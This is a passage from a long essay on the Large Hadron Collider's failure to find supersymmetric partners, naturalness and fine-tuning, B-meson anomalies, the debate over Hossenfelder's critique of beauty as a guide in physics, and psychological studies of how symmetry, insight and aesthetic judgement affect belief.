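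Sekmen's review of CMS includes mass limits of up to 2,500 GeV for gluinos that travel a measurable distance before they decay. But if the gluino is only slightly heavier than the neutralino, the visible particles carry little energy and the search is much harder. *LHC Run-3, Dark Matter and Supersymmetric Spectra in the Spersymmetric Pati-Salam Model* (Muhammad, Khan and colleagues, 2026) puts the ATLAS limit for that case at only about 1,200 GeV.

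### The limits as fine-tuning

Physicists can estimate the fine-tuning these limits imply from the correction that supersymmetry's incomplete cancellation leaves to the squared Higgs mass. For top squarks of mass $\tilde m$, this correction is proportional to $\tilde m^2 \ln(\Lambda/\tilde m)$, so it depends a good deal on $\Lambda$, the unknown energy at which the partners get their extra mass. If the correction is 100 times the measured squared mass, something else has to cancel it to about one part in 100.

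| Top squark mass | Correction if Λ is 10⁵ GeV | Correction if Λ is 10¹⁶ GeV |
|---|---|---|
| 200 GeV | 2.4 times | 12 times |
| 600 GeV | 18 times | 110 times |
| 1,000 GeV | 45 times | 290 times |
| 1,230 GeV | 65 times | 440 times |

With top squarks at the ATLAS limit of 1,230 GeV, supersymmetry needs tuning of between one part in 65 and one part in 440. That is still far less than the Standard Model, which needs tuning to 32 digits if its cut-off is at the Planck scale. But supersymmetry was supposed to remove the need for careful adjustment, and in 1988 Barbieri and Giudice had set the boundary for acceptable tuning at about one part in 10.

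Physicists have since come to accept more fine-tuning. One of the CMS studies in Sekmen's review applies a naturalness requirement that allows tuning values up to 200. Its measure of tuning considers only low-energy effects and usually gives smaller values than Barbieri and Giudice's, so tolerance has grown by more than a direct comparison of the limits suggests.

Giudice went further in 2013, writing that the most attractive supersymmetric model to survive the first run was, technically speaking, unnatural. In that model the partners of the quarks are tens or hundreds of times as heavy as the gluinos. If the gluinos are just beyond the present limits, the top squarks would have a mass of at least about 60,000 GeV. With that mass and $\Lambda$ at 10¹⁶ GeV, the formula gives tuning of about one part in a million, which some theorists now accept.

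### When it is reasonable to accept more tuning

Theorists did not have to drop supersymmetry when the first searches failed, but they should have become less confident in it. Suppose a theorist had given a 50 per cent chance to partner particles that the collider would certainly find, 20 per cent to partners too heavy for it to find, and 30 per cent to there being no partners at all. After the collider finds nothing, the chance of heavy partners rises from 20 per cent to $0.2/(0.2+0.3)$, or 40 per cent, but the chance that supersymmetry is right at all falls from 70 to 40 per cent. It would be a mistake to raise the expected masses after every failed search without losing any confidence in the theory.

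Giudice's unnatural model is easier to defend because he gave up the claim that it was natural. He liked it because it unifies the forces, offers a candidate for dark matter and gives a Higgs mass in the right range. Those are reasons to pursue the model, but, as Giudice said, they don't imply that the collider should find any of its particles.

It is harder to judge theorists who keep naturalness as a principle and change only how much tuning they accept. According to *The life cycle of scientific principles*, treating an idea as a principle partly shields it from challenge, while formulating it mathematically can make it easier to test by marking which theories satisfy it. Naturalness has formulas for the amount of tuning, but physicists have never agreed on how much is too much. A theorist can therefore accept every result from the collider and still call the surviving models natural.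 Changing the threshold is reasonable if the reason for it would have been just as good had the collider found particles beyond the Higgs boson. Anderson and Castaño's 1995 argument about theories that are sensitive for every value of their parameters meets this standard, but the fact that the old threshold now rules out all the popular models does not justify changing it.

### What the searches could not exclude

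Supersymmetric particles may exist within the collider's range but have gone undetected. The best candidates are light higgsinos, the partners of the Higgs boson, which naturalness favours. Their masses can be so close together that their decays release hardly any visible energy. Sekmen reports that CMS excludes charged higgsinos only up to 210 GeV in one standard dark matter model, and that masses up to about 1,000 GeV remain well motivated.

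CMS physicists also tested about 500,000 versions of a broader supersymmetric model with 19 adjustable parameters. The versions that survived the searches tended to have heavier particles than the full set, but the searches didn't eliminate the model. Even after the physicists added requirements from dark matter and naturalness, a clear group remained in which the lightest charged partner is below 1,000 GeV and only about 1 GeV heavier than the neutralino. The study used only some of the CMS searches, so others may shrink this group.

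Measurements of the Higgs boson provide evidence against very light top squarks, however they decay. Top squarks would change how often the collider produces Higgs bosons and how often these decay into two photons. For a simple case, Giudice estimated that top squarks of 200 GeV would have a combined effect of 50 per cent, but the measured rate agrees with the Standard Model to roughly 10 per cent. At 1,000 GeV the effect would be only 2 per cent, which is too small to detect so far.

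Heavier partners are also possible. Muhammad and colleagues found versions of supersymmetry with partners between about 1,000 and 3,500 GeV that fit the collider limits and give the right amount of dark matter. No collider can exclude partners too heavy for it to make, so the null result does not rule out supersymmetry. It is much stronger evidence against the expectation that partners would be light and easy to find. Theorists can still build natural models that avoid the limits, but Giudice complained that these often need so many special features that they merely move the tuning from the Higgs mass to the choice of model.

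### The B-meson anomalies

Experimenters can also look for heavy particles indirectly, through their effects on rare decays. B mesons contain a bottom quark or its antiquark. CERN's *Studying beautiful flavour transitions* explains that about once in ten million decays, the bottom quark turns into a strange quark and a pair of muons. In the Standard Model this happens only through quantum loops, so a new particle could noticeably change the decay's rate or the angles at which its products fly off. *Flavour Changing Neutral Current decays at LHCb* (Langenbruch, 2026) notes that such measurements can be sensitive to masses of around 100,000 GeV, far beyond what the collider can produce directly.

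The strongest discrepancy comes from LHCb, a smaller experiment at the collider that specialises in these decays. Its main result, *Comprehensive analysis of the $B^0\to K^{*0}\mu^+\mu^-$ decay* (2025), concerns a neutral B meson that decays into two muons and a particle containing a strange quark. Individual angular measurements differ from the Standard Model by at most 2.7 standard deviations. The collaboration also fitted all the angles together by varying $C_9$, a number that sets the strength of one interaction between the quarks and the muons. The best-fit value was about a fifth below the prediction. The discrepancy was 3.6 to 3.8 standard deviations from the angles alone, and 4.0 to 4.1 with the decay rate included. Chance alone would produce a difference of at least 4 standard deviations about once in 16,000 times, but particle physicists normally require 5 to claim a discovery.

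The larger worry is that the prediction may be wrong. The bottom quark can also produce a charm quark and its antiquark, which then turn into the muons. This charm loop can imitate a change in $C_9$, and the strong force makes it very hard to calculate. Langenbruch therefore says physicists cannot claim evidence for new physics despite the high significance.

Theorists disagree about how large the charm effects are. Bordone, Isidori and Tinari (2026), in *Disentangling short- vs. long-distance dynamics in $B\to K^{*}\mu^+\mu^-$*, determined them from the data and found a tension of no more than 2 standard deviations. By contrast, *Probing unknown nonperturbative effects in $b\to s\ell\ell$ with inclusive and exclusive observables* (2026) argues that one proposed charm effect could hardly be large enough to explain some of the anomalies, even if all its contributions added up. *The Semileptonic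 B Frontier* (2026), a review from October, estimates the same effect at a few per cent of $C_9$, though it can be larger under more specially chosen assumptions.

Also in October, CERN reported that CMS had measured the rates of six related decays and found small differences from the prediction that were consistent across all six. CERN called the signs of a problem "far from conclusive". Similar decays agree with the Standard Model. For example, Juan Castella (2026), in *Recent results in $b\to s\ell\ell$ transitions at LHCb*, gives a ratio of muon to electron decays of 1.08, with an uncertainty of about 0.15. The Standard Model predicts 1, and a new particle might change the ratio by affecting muons and electrons differently. In November, LHCb's *Evidence for the decay $B^0\to\mu^+\mu^-$* (2026) reported the first evidence from a single experiment that neutral B mesons decay into two muons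 and nothing else, at a rate that agrees with the Standard Model.

A recent LHCb result is another reason for caution. In 2021 the collaboration reported a difference of 3.1 standard deviations between electron and muon decays, but the difference disappeared the next year when the collaboration accounted better for particles it had mistaken for electrons.

If a new particle is causing the remaining anomalies, finding it would be a major discovery, but it wouldn't necessarily support naturalness, because such a particle need not protect the Higgs mass. LHCb recorded about three times as much data in the collider's latest run as in the first two combined, but has not yet used the new data for its main measurement of the anomalies.

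## What physicists and philosophers concluded

The Large Hadron Collider showed that many theorists had been wrong to expect new particles not far above the Higgs boson's mass. Physicists still disagree about whether the theorists' taste for beautiful theories was to blame. Sabine Hossenfelder thinks it was, and that the mistake goes well beyond one failed prediction. Her critics reply that beauty has been a good guide in physics, or that the remaining problems are very hard whatever guide physicists use.

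### Hossenfelder's argument

Hossenfelder's explanation starts with a shortage of data. In the 1950s and 1960s, experimenters kept discovering particles that nobody had expected, and theorists built the Standard Model from the results. Now, according to Appell's (2018) review of *Lost in Math* for Physics World, theorists need experiments to test their models, but experiments have become so expensive that experimenters need theorists to tell them where to look. In *The crisis in physics is not only about physics* (2019), a post on her blog Backreaction, Hossenfelder describes a vicious cycle in which costly experiments lead to fewer chance discoveries, and without discoveries physicists don't develop the technology that would make the next experiments cheaper.

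Theorists then had to choose their problems in some other way. Hossenfelder argues that many concentrated on a few "big problems", such as the small mass of the Higgs boson. Several of these are problems only for someone who expects a theory's parameters to be natural. Students learn during their training which topics are worthwhile, and later judge their own and their colleagues' work by what they learned, so they can pick up an aesthetic criterion without anyone having to argue for it.

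Career incentives made the habit hard to break. In a 2018 post on Backreaction, Hossenfelder complains that universities worsen group-think by rewarding scientists who work on popular topics. The economist Robin Hanson explains the incentive in *Can Foundational Physics Be Saved?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. When theory and data can be checked against each other many times within a career, a theorist can get ahead by explaining new results. When new data are scarce for a long time, a theorist may do better by joining whichever group has the most fashionable idea of beauty.

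Finally, physicists tested their theories but not the criteria they had used to choose them. When an experiment found nothing, they often adjusted the theory and kept the criterion. For example, theorists repeatedly lowered the rate at which they expected dark matter particles to interact with ordinary matter, to keep it below experimental limits. In a comment under *Physicists still lost in math* (2020), Hossenfelder says that arguments from beauty were acceptable for the first ten years after physicists completed the Standard Model, and that the mistake was to keep using them after the data had gone against them. This is a milder view than her book's subtitle, *How Beauty Leads Physics Astray*, suggests.

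There is good evidence that aesthetic criteria guided the choice of theories. In *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), Mättig and Stöltzner used questionnaires and interviews from 2011 and 2012 with physicists at the collider. They call naturalness arguably the most influential principle of the previous two decades for building models beyond the Standard Model. The step about careers is harder to check, because a popular topic attracts citations whether or not people find it beautiful.

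### Working on inconsistencies

Hossenfelder advises physicists to look for contradictions in their theories instead of trying to make the theories prettier. She argues that the great theoretical predictions, such as those of Einstein, Dirac and Higgs, all came from resolving an inconsistency in the theories of the time. Dirac, for instance, had to reconcile quantum mechanics with special relativity. Her list of present inconsistencies includes the lack of a quantum theory of gravity, some aspects of dark matter and dark energy, and some issues with quantum field theory, the framework behind the Standard Model. It also includes the measurement problem, which is that quantum mechanics has a special rule for measuring a particle, even though the measuring device is made of particles too and should obey the same equations as everything else.

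The history of the Higgs boson supports this advice, since the collider's only guaranteed discovery followed from a consistency constraint. But Hossenfelder's list of successes leaves out the attempts that failed, as do the lists that defenders of beauty give. The charm quark is also awkward for her argument, because she herself counts it as something physicists predicted with a naturalness argument.

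Her rule would not have kept theorists away from string theory either, because string theory is an attempt to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics. When a reader raised this in a comment on her 2019 post, Hossenfelder answered that the original motivation was fine, but that string theorists never showed that their theory solves the problem and kept adding fixes when it conflicted with observation. Her answer is reasonable, but it means her remedy helps physicists choose a problem but not decide when to give up on a solution. She admits in the same post that she may be on the wrong track.

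### Wilczek's and Butterfield's replies

Wilczek defends beauty as a research guide by pointing out that symmetry is at the core of the Standard Model and helped physicists discover it, and that modern cosmology relies on both symmetry and simplicity. He concludes that physics needs "more beautiful ideas, not fewer". In his view, Hossenfelder's real target is self-satisfaction, which lets physicists lose touch with reality, and the worst case is the doctrine that agreement among scientists can replace experimental evidence.

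He also accuses her of dismissing some ideas too early. Experimenters have not seen protons decay, for example, but they have found that neutrinos have small masses, which unified theories also predicted. This is weaker evidence for unification than proton decay would be, because physicists can add neutrino masses to the Standard Model without unifying any forces. Wilczek argues that progress has been slow because earlier physicists were so successful that their theories are hard to improve.

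His examples show that beauty can be a good guide while experiments are plentiful. Hossenfelder could accept this, since her complaint is about what happened after experiments became scarcer.

Butterfield agrees with much more of the book. In *Lost in Math?*, he mainly objects that Hossenfelder makes physicists look more naive than they are. He thinks physicists who appeal to beauty know that their taste depends on past successes and can mislead them. Many string theorists would now defend their work by citing the calculations it makes possible, such as those about black holes, rather than its beauty. Supersymmetry may be a valuable tool for understanding quantum field theory even if it does not describe nature.

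He also distinguishes being stuck from being lost. A field can run out of useful data without having taken a wrong turn, and nobody is to blame if there were no supersymmetric particles for the collider to find. This is fair, but physicists who know their guide is fallible still need a way to notice when it has failed, and without useful data they may not have one.

Butterfield accepts Hossenfelder's criticism that fundamental physics is too conformist and neglects good problems. Steven Weinberg told her that physicists have no really satisfactory theory of quantum mechanics, yet few work on the measurement problem. Butterfield endorses several of her practical suggestions, including relying less on two-year fellowships, which encourage short-term thinking, and offering grants of one or two years to scientists who want to learn a new field because their own has become less promising.

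### Giudice's post-naturalness era

Gian Giudice, who helped to invent the standard measure of fine-tuning, writes in *The Dawn of the Post-Naturalness Era* (2017) that physicists must rethink principles they have relied on for decades, not merely discard some models. He calls the situation a "krisis", the Greek word for a turning point, and hopes for a change as deep as the one that produced quantum mechanics. Failing to find something can help bring about such a change, as when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether in 1887.

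Giudice argues that naturalness was so influential partly because it implied new particles at energies that existing or planned colliders could reach. That made it a good principle to pursue, since physicists could expect an answer within their careers, but it did not make the particles any more likely to exist.

He thinks the Higgs mass still needs an explanation. If the collider rules out the natural solutions, he argues, physicists are like a doctor who cannot find the right diagnosis but cannot simply declare the patient cured. The comparison assumes that the Higgs mass is a problem that needs solving, which Hossenfelder disputes.

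Some newer explanations rely on the history of the universe instead of a new symmetry. In one proposal, called the relaxion, an unknown field slowly changed the Higgs mass parameter in the early universe. When the parameter reached the point where the Higgs field begins to give particles their masses, the resulting reaction stopped the change. The parameter is small because it stopped near that point, so the theory does not need partner particles just above the Higgs mass. Giudice suspects that symmetry may be "running out of fuel" as a guide, since some symmetries may appear only at low energies and be absent from the deepest laws.

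Giudice has become less confident in one aesthetic criterion, but he still uses others to decide what to pursue. He calls it "awfully shortsighted" to explain dark matter by adding just one or two particles, because he believes that nature follows a grand scheme. He also finds it hard to believe that the current theory of the Higgs boson's interactions is final, because they lack the elegance of the other forces. He defends relying on such criteria by arguing that Einstein could hardly have found general relativity by trying to repair the small error in Mercury's predicted orbit. The obvious repair was to add a planet, as Urbain Le Verrier proposed, but that planet does not exist.

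### Whether other tastes would have found more

Blaming beauty for the lack of discoveries requires estimating what physicists with different tastes would have found. It is fairly clear that a field that disliked supersymmetry would have found no more heavy particles, such as superpartners, with the same collider, because theorists' preferences do not affect which particles exist. Light particles are a possible exception. Strassler told Wolchover that traces of them could still be unnoticed in the collider's data, and physicists less attached to naturalness might have looked for them sooner, though nobody has found any so far.

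Strassler thinks particle physics has slowed because a lucky period has ended for now. For 125 years the field was easy, because one discovery led to the next. Cari Cesarotti, a theorist at CERN, worries that talk of a crisis makes things worse, because talented students who keep hearing that particle physics is dead will leave, and the field will solve fewer problems.

In *The Present Phase of Stagnation in the Foundations of Physics Is Not Normal*, an essay for Nautilus, Hossenfelder responds to the view that the problems are simply hard. She points out that societies invest more in the foundations of physics than ever before and get nothing new, and asks why they should hire more physicists if it doesn't help. But the problems may have become harder faster than investment has grown, and her own account of rising experimental costs suggests that they have. Either a bad guide or hard problems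 would produce few results, even in a large field, so the lack of results can't show which explanation is right.

The success of a neglected idea would be much better evidence against the field's taste. None of the less popular approaches to quantum gravity has yet made a successful new prediction, but fewer people have worked on them. Cosmologists have done better in the same period, and Wilczek calls the last thirty years a golden age for their subject. They also value symmetry and simplicity, but they have had a steady supply of new observations. The comparison suggests that the shortage of data harmed the field more than its taste did, although it also fits Hossenfelder's view that taste does harm mainly when data are scarce.

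Different tastes might also have led to different experiments. Woit (2020), in *Do Particle Physicists Continue to Make Empty Promises?*, blames theorists for most of their own troubles but thinks experimenters face real physical and financial limits. He sees little sign of promising non-collider experiments that lack only funding. Hossenfelder objected in the comments that even preparing a proposal for a large experiment takes money and expert staff, and particle physics has most of both. The lack of proposals is therefore weak evidence that there are no good ideas, much as the lack of rivals to string theory is weak evidence that no good alternatives exist.

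Theory is where more variety could have helped most. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 theorists can work on five approaches, exactly one of which is right. The favourite has a 40 per cent chance of being the right one, and the others have 15 per cent each. If $n$ people work on the right approach, they succeed with probability $n/(n+100)$, so each extra person helps less than the one before. If everyone works on the favourite, the chance of success is $0.4 \times 1000/1100$, or about 36 per cent. With 600 on the favourite and 100 on each of the others, it is

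$$0.4 \times \tfrac{600}{700} + 4 \times 0.15 \times \tfrac{100}{200} \approx 0.64.$$

Spreading researchers across several approaches helps a great deal here, even though the theorists, guided by taste, had correctly picked the most promising one. The benefit disappears if nobody can succeed without data from a machine that doesn't exist.

It may also be hard to get physicists to work on a wider range of topics. *Our Bargain* (2017), a physicist's post on the blog 4gravitons, supports better incentives but predicts that many physicists would still work on unproductive topics, because they keep doing what they know how to do. A field with more varied tastes would probably not have found more particles. It might have made more progress on problems such as measurement in quantum mechanics, but there is no good way to estimate how much.

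### Two surveys of physicists

Two recent surveys asked physicists what they believe. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) collected 85 questionnaires from the 151 registered participants at a conference on black holes in August 2024. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) put similar questions online through the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine* between 28 July and 9 September 2025. It was open to anyone, and 1,675 people took part.

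| Answer | Big Mysteries, 2025 | Copenhagen, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Best candidate for quantum gravity** | | |
| String theory | 18.9% | 21% |
| Gravity is not quantum | 17.7% | 9% |
| Loop quantum gravity | 12.7% | 6% |
| No opinion | 28.7% | 24% |
| **What explains the constants of nature** | | |
| Brute facts that need no explanation | 26.0% | 33% |
| Selection in a multiverse | 19.9% | 24% |
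| A principle such as naturalness | 15.7% | not offered |

String theory was the most popular named theory in both surveys, but about four out of five respondents did not choose it. The share who did choose it does not show how confident they were. A physicist who gives string theory a 30 per cent chance and every rival 10 per cent should choose it as the best candidate, even though they think it is probably wrong.

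The question about constants measures support for naturalness even less directly, because it was about why the constants have values that allow life. The answer "a principle" could mean something other than naturalness, and a physicist could choose brute facts and still think the hierarchy problem is worth working on.

The larger survey is not necessarily more accurate, because neither sample was random. In Copenhagen, 16 of the 78 people who gave a single answer chose string theory. If the samples had been random, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points for that result and about 2 for the online survey. But suppose that 30 per cent of all physicists favour string theory, and that those who don't are twice as likely to answer an online poll. String theory would then get $0.3/(0.3 + 2 \times 0.7)$, or about 18 per cent, however many people took part. Afshordi and colleagues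 accordingly call their results a snapshot, not an estimate for all physicists.

Even a perfect sample would measure only opinion. Physicists read the same textbooks and talk to each other, so they can share mistakes that a larger sample would not cancel out. Their answers to different questions are also correlated. Of the 315 people who chose string theory, 172 (54.6 per cent) also said that the radiation from a black hole preserves information about what fell in, compared with 30.5 per cent of all respondents. The surveys are useful for showing that opinion is divided, which is evidence against calling any of these theories the consensus.

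### Three separate charges against beauty

Critics of beauty as a research guide often conflate three complaints: that it led physicists to the wrong theories, that it narrowed the range of ideas, and that physicists mistook it for evidence.

The case of naturalness clearly supports the complaint that beauty leads physicists to wrong theories. Naturalness led many theorists to expect light superpartners, which the Large Hadron Collider did not find. The simplest unified theory, SU(5), also failed its experimental test. But symmetry helped physicists build the Standard Model, and nobody has tested string theory, so the record does not show that relying on beauty usually leads to wrong theories.

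There is also good evidence that the range of ideas was narrow, but beauty was not the only cause. In December 2015 the collider's data seemed to show a new particle decaying into two photons. Butterfield, citing Hossenfelder's book, reports ten papers on it within a day and about 500 within eight months, some of which were cited 300 times. The signal was a statistical fluctuation and disappeared with more data. These theorists were crowding around a measurement, which suggests that they would have crowded around something even without a shared sense of beauty. Nobody knows what the neglected ideas would have produced, so the harm from the crowding is unknown.

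The charge that physicists as a field mistook beauty for evidence has the least support. In *Science needs reason to be trusted*, Hossenfelder (2017) accuses her colleagues of championing theories without demanding evidence for them. Dirac did treat beauty as evidence, and a few prominent theorists kept believing in supersymmetry after losing bets on it. But most signers of the Copenhagen bet wagered against supersymmetry. Giudice recalls that Guido Altarelli, who led CERN's theory division at the time, predicted in 2003 that the collider would find the Higgs boson and nothing else.

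Mättig and Stöltzner found that many physicists were rather undecided in 2011 about whether the collider would find the Standard Model's Higgs boson, and that some preferred other explanations of particle masses. Theorists had long complained that the Higgs mechanism looked ad hoc, so taste may have made some of them doubt a theory that was right. Physicists accepted the new particle quickly once experimenters had found it. Hossenfelder wrote in 2020 that particle physicists had largely stopped using the naturalness argument that had misled them about the collider, but complained that they had never worked out why thousands of them had believed it.

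## Experiments and surveys on the sense of beauty

Psychologists have tested whether a claim can seem true because of how it looks or how it feels to work it out, but they haven't studied why so many particle physicists trusted naturalness. Other researchers have asked mathematicians and scientists what they find beautiful and whether they trust their sense of beauty.

### Symmetry and ease

In 2008 Rolf Reber, Morten Brun and Karoline Mitterndorfer tested whether people use symmetry as a sign that a sum is correct. They showed participants sums in which two dot patterns were supposed to add up to a third, and asked them to decide quickly whether each sum was right. Participants accepted more sums, both right and wrong, when the patterns were symmetrical. If symmetry had only made the dots easier to count, participants should have rejected more of the wrong sums.

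Reber and his colleagues related the result to processing fluency, or how easily the mind takes something in. People tend to like what they can process easily, perhaps because it is often familiar, according to the review *Fluency, prediction and motivation*. They may also believe it more readily. *When numbers fail* describes an earlier experiment by Reber and Norbert Schwarz in which people rated a statement as truer when its colour made it easier to read. Fluency doesn't explain every effect of symmetry, though. Some psychologists had proposed that ease makes things look bigger, which implies that symmetrical numbers such as 44 should look bigger than 43. Reber, Christensen and Meier (2014), in *Effects of meaning and symmetry on judgments of size*, found that symmetry made them look smaller.

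The dot experiment is very different from theoretical physics, since its participants had to answer quickly, whereas a physicist can spend years on a theory. But the experiment does show that people may rely on symmetry when they have no time to check an answer, and that this can make them accept wrong answers too.

### Moments of insight

Physicists often describe a theory's appeal as a moment when everything falls into place. *The dark side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such a moment can make an unrelated claim more believable. The 300 participants read 26 statements, each containing a scrambled word that they had 20 seconds to unscramble. Half the statements were false, including one that placed the Cocos Islands, which belong to Australia, in "idnionsea". According to Warren's *Eureka moments have a "dark side"* (2019), participants solved about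 60 per cent of the anagrams and reported an "aha" moment on 39 per cent of trials.

Participants gave higher truth ratings to statements whose anagrams they had solved, even when the statements were false. The effect was largest, at 0.63 standard deviations, when they also had an aha moment. If two bell curves are that far apart, a random rating from the higher one exceeds a random rating from the lower one about 67 per cent of the time.

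In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) then used claims that nobody can easily check, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion". They scrambled the last word of each claim, and participants rated the claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). They recruited 1,500 people, repeated the experiment on another 1,500, and ran a second experiment that gave hints for the anagrams.

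| Experiment | Mean rating with an aha moment | Mean rating without | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 7.21 | 6.35 | 0.23 |
| Repeat | 7.34 | 6.52 | 0.25 |
| With hints | 7.54 | 6.60 | 0.23 |
| With hints, claim shown ten seconds after the anagram | 6.20 | 6.02 | 0.03 |

The effect is smaller than in 2020, but the replication makes it unlikely to be a fluke. It is less clear that the aha moment causes it, because the experimenters could decide who got anagrams but not who had an aha moment. Someone who already thinks free will is an illusion may find that the missing word comes to mind more suddenly. This would also explain why the effect disappeared in the last row of the table, where participants solved the anagram before they saw the claim. Laukkonen and his colleagues found that the most believable claims did not produce more aha moments than the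 least believable ones. That counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since people differ in which claims they believe.

Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids the problem. Participants who unscrambled part of a claim before rating it gave an average rating of 6.94, while those who rated it first gave 5.97. So working on the puzzle probably made the claims seem truer, regardless of how much the aha moment contributed.

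Aha moments are still useful, because they usually come with correct solutions. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, experimenters primed people to see the wrong word, but even these false aha moments felt weaker than correct ones. Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023), in *The illusion of insight*, found that detailed warnings made false aha moments less common but did not prevent them entirely.

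A theorist who sees why a long calculation works therefore has good reason to trust it. Some of that confidence might carry over to the separate claim that the calculation describes nature. No one has tested this on physicists, and an effect that disappears after ten seconds could not by itself sustain a belief for a whole career.

### What mathematicians mean by beauty

Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students, to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. They then looked at which adjectives went together and found that the ratings varied along four largely independent dimensions, which they named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision.

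"Beautiful" had a correlation of 0.75 with "elegant" and 0.57 with "enlightening", but only 0.08 with "simple", where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Many mathematicians and philosophers have said that beauty in a proof is mostly simplicity. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that simple proofs are easier to remember, so people who try to think of a beautiful proof tend to recall a simple one.

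If physicists use the word in the same way, the higher prior probability of simple hypotheses gives little support to their sense of beauty. But equations may differ from proofs. *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) reviews a study in which twenty mathematics undergraduates sorted 64 equations by beauty. The students tended to prefer equations with fewer symbols, and they also preferred equations they already knew.

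### Whether they agree

If beauty is a reliable sign of anything, competent judges should at least roughly agree about it. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) showed 112 mathematicians a single proof from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the perfect proofs. The proof establishes that if a finite set of points in a plane do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them.

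The proof starts with a line through at least two of the points and another of the points off that line, chosen so that the distance between them is as small as possible. If this line contained three of the points, two of them would be on the same side of the spot nearest the chosen point (or one would be exactly on that spot). Of these two, the one nearer the spot would then be even closer to the line joining the chosen point to the farther one, which contradicts the choice.

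The editors of the collection called this proof "simply the best", but 60.4 per cent of the mathematicians rated it below the midpoint for aesthetics and only 31.5 per cent rated it above. Neither their field nor their career stage predicted their ratings. However, the aesthetic score was based on the words "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking", and a mathematician could find this short proof beautiful without finding it profound.

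Sa and her colleagues found much more agreement with a different method, comparative judgement, in which people choose the more beautiful of two items at a time and a statistical model turns the choices into a ranking. British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates agreed both within and across the groups. The two results are compatible if mathematicians rank things similarly but have different standards. For example, one might score three proofs 9, 8 and 7 out of 10 and another might score them 5, 4 and 3. Both put the proofs in the same order, and the order is what matters when someone is choosing which idea to pursue. In her doctoral thesis, Sa adds that people who agree about which objects are beautiful still seem to disagree about what makes them so.

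Even people with no mathematical training agree to some extent in their aesthetic intuitions about mathematics. In separate experiments, Johnson and Steinerberger (2019), in *Intuitions about mathematical beauty*, asked lay people how similar mathematical arguments were to landscape paintings and to piano music. Participants tended to match the same arguments with the same works, and Scientific American reports that their choices of paintings roughly agreed with those of eight mathematicians. When participants rated beauty directly, they relied on elegance, profundity and clarity for both arguments and artworks. But as Warren points out, the experiments did not test whether lay people treat beauty as a guide to truth.

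Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy in any case, because people can copy each other. In *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein gave 203 mathematicians the same proof as before and told half of them which book it came from. Pure mathematicians who knew the source rated the proof more highly than those who didn't, while applied mathematicians showed no such effect. The book's reputation may have meant more to pure mathematicians because Erdős worked mostly in their field.

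Individual judgements are not very stable either. In a brain-imaging study by Semir Zeki and colleagues, 15 mathematicians rated 60 equations twice, a few weeks apart, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.61. The second rating used only three categories, which probably lowered the correlation somewhat.

### What scientists say about beauty

The sociologist Brandon Vaidyanathan and his colleagues surveyed 3,442 physicists and biologists in India, Italy, the UK and the US, and interviewed 215. Vaidyanathan explains in Theos' *Beauty is truth* that they presented the project as a study of "Work and Well-Being in Science" to avoid attracting only people who care about beauty. Vaidyanathan (2022) reports that most respondents said beauty had drawn them to science, and that beauty shapes how scientists choose theories and design experiments.

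Respondents were more sceptical about beauty as evidence. Vaidyanathan's team found that 27 per cent agreed that beautiful mathematics is a guide to truth, while 34 per cent disagreed. For the claim that elegant theories are more likely to be correct than inelegant ones, 23 per cent agreed and 39 per cent disagreed. Physicists agreed more often than biologists, but most physicists did not endorse either claim.

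These answers count against the charge that physicists as a field mistake beauty for evidence. Beauty may still influence what physicists believe, because people are often unaware of what affects their judgements. Participants in the anagram experiments, for example, would presumably have denied that unscrambling a word is evidence about free will. The question about elegant theories is also less revealing than it seems, because a physicist could agree that elegance raises a theory's chances without accepting any theory for its elegance.

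The survey also asked scientists what they find beautiful. They mentioned the phenomena they study, their instruments, experiments and theories, and even teaching. *The Beauty of Understanding* (2023) concludes that the beauty of understanding something connects all of these. But people can feel that they understand something when they don't, so someone who finds an idea beautiful may still lack the understanding that would help them judge it. In an experiment that measured people's understanding of a proof in three ways, how beautiful they found the proof was moderately related to how well they said they understood it, but almost unrelated to their results on two tests of understanding.

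### A study that would test experts' taste

None of this research measures whether experts' sense of beauty predicts which theories turn out to be right. The experiments use simple tasks, mostly with non-experts, and the surveys record opinions. In an interview with Campbell in *What Role Does Beauty Have in the World of Science?*, Vaidyanathan calls for more experiments and for surveys that follow scientists over time. Those would help show how beauty affects scientists, but they would also need to track whether the theories turned out to be right.

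A direct test would start with a list of new theories that experiments are already due to test. The list would have to include unpopular theories, because otherwise the theories that experts find attractive would get most of the tests. Experts would judge which theory in each pair is more beautiful, without seeing the authors' names, to reduce the influence of reputation. They would also estimate each theory's probability of passing its test. The researchers would seal these judgements until the results arrived. If adding the beauty rankings to the stated probabilities improved the forecasts' Brier scores, beauty would carry information that the experts had not already taken into account.

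The hard part is getting enough successes. Suppose the researchers collect 1,000 theories and 10 turn out to be right. If beauty is irrelevant, each of the 10 has an even chance of being in the more beautiful half, and at least 9 will be there about 1 per cent of the time. The researchers might reasonably require a result that unlikely before they conclude that beauty matters. Now suppose that theories in the more beautiful half really are twice as likely to be right. The chance that at least 9 of the 10 are in that half is then only

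$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10} + 10\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{9}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 0.10,$$

so the study would miss a very useful sense of beauty nine times out of ten. With 100 successes and an equally strict standard, it would detect the same effect about 86 per cent of the time.

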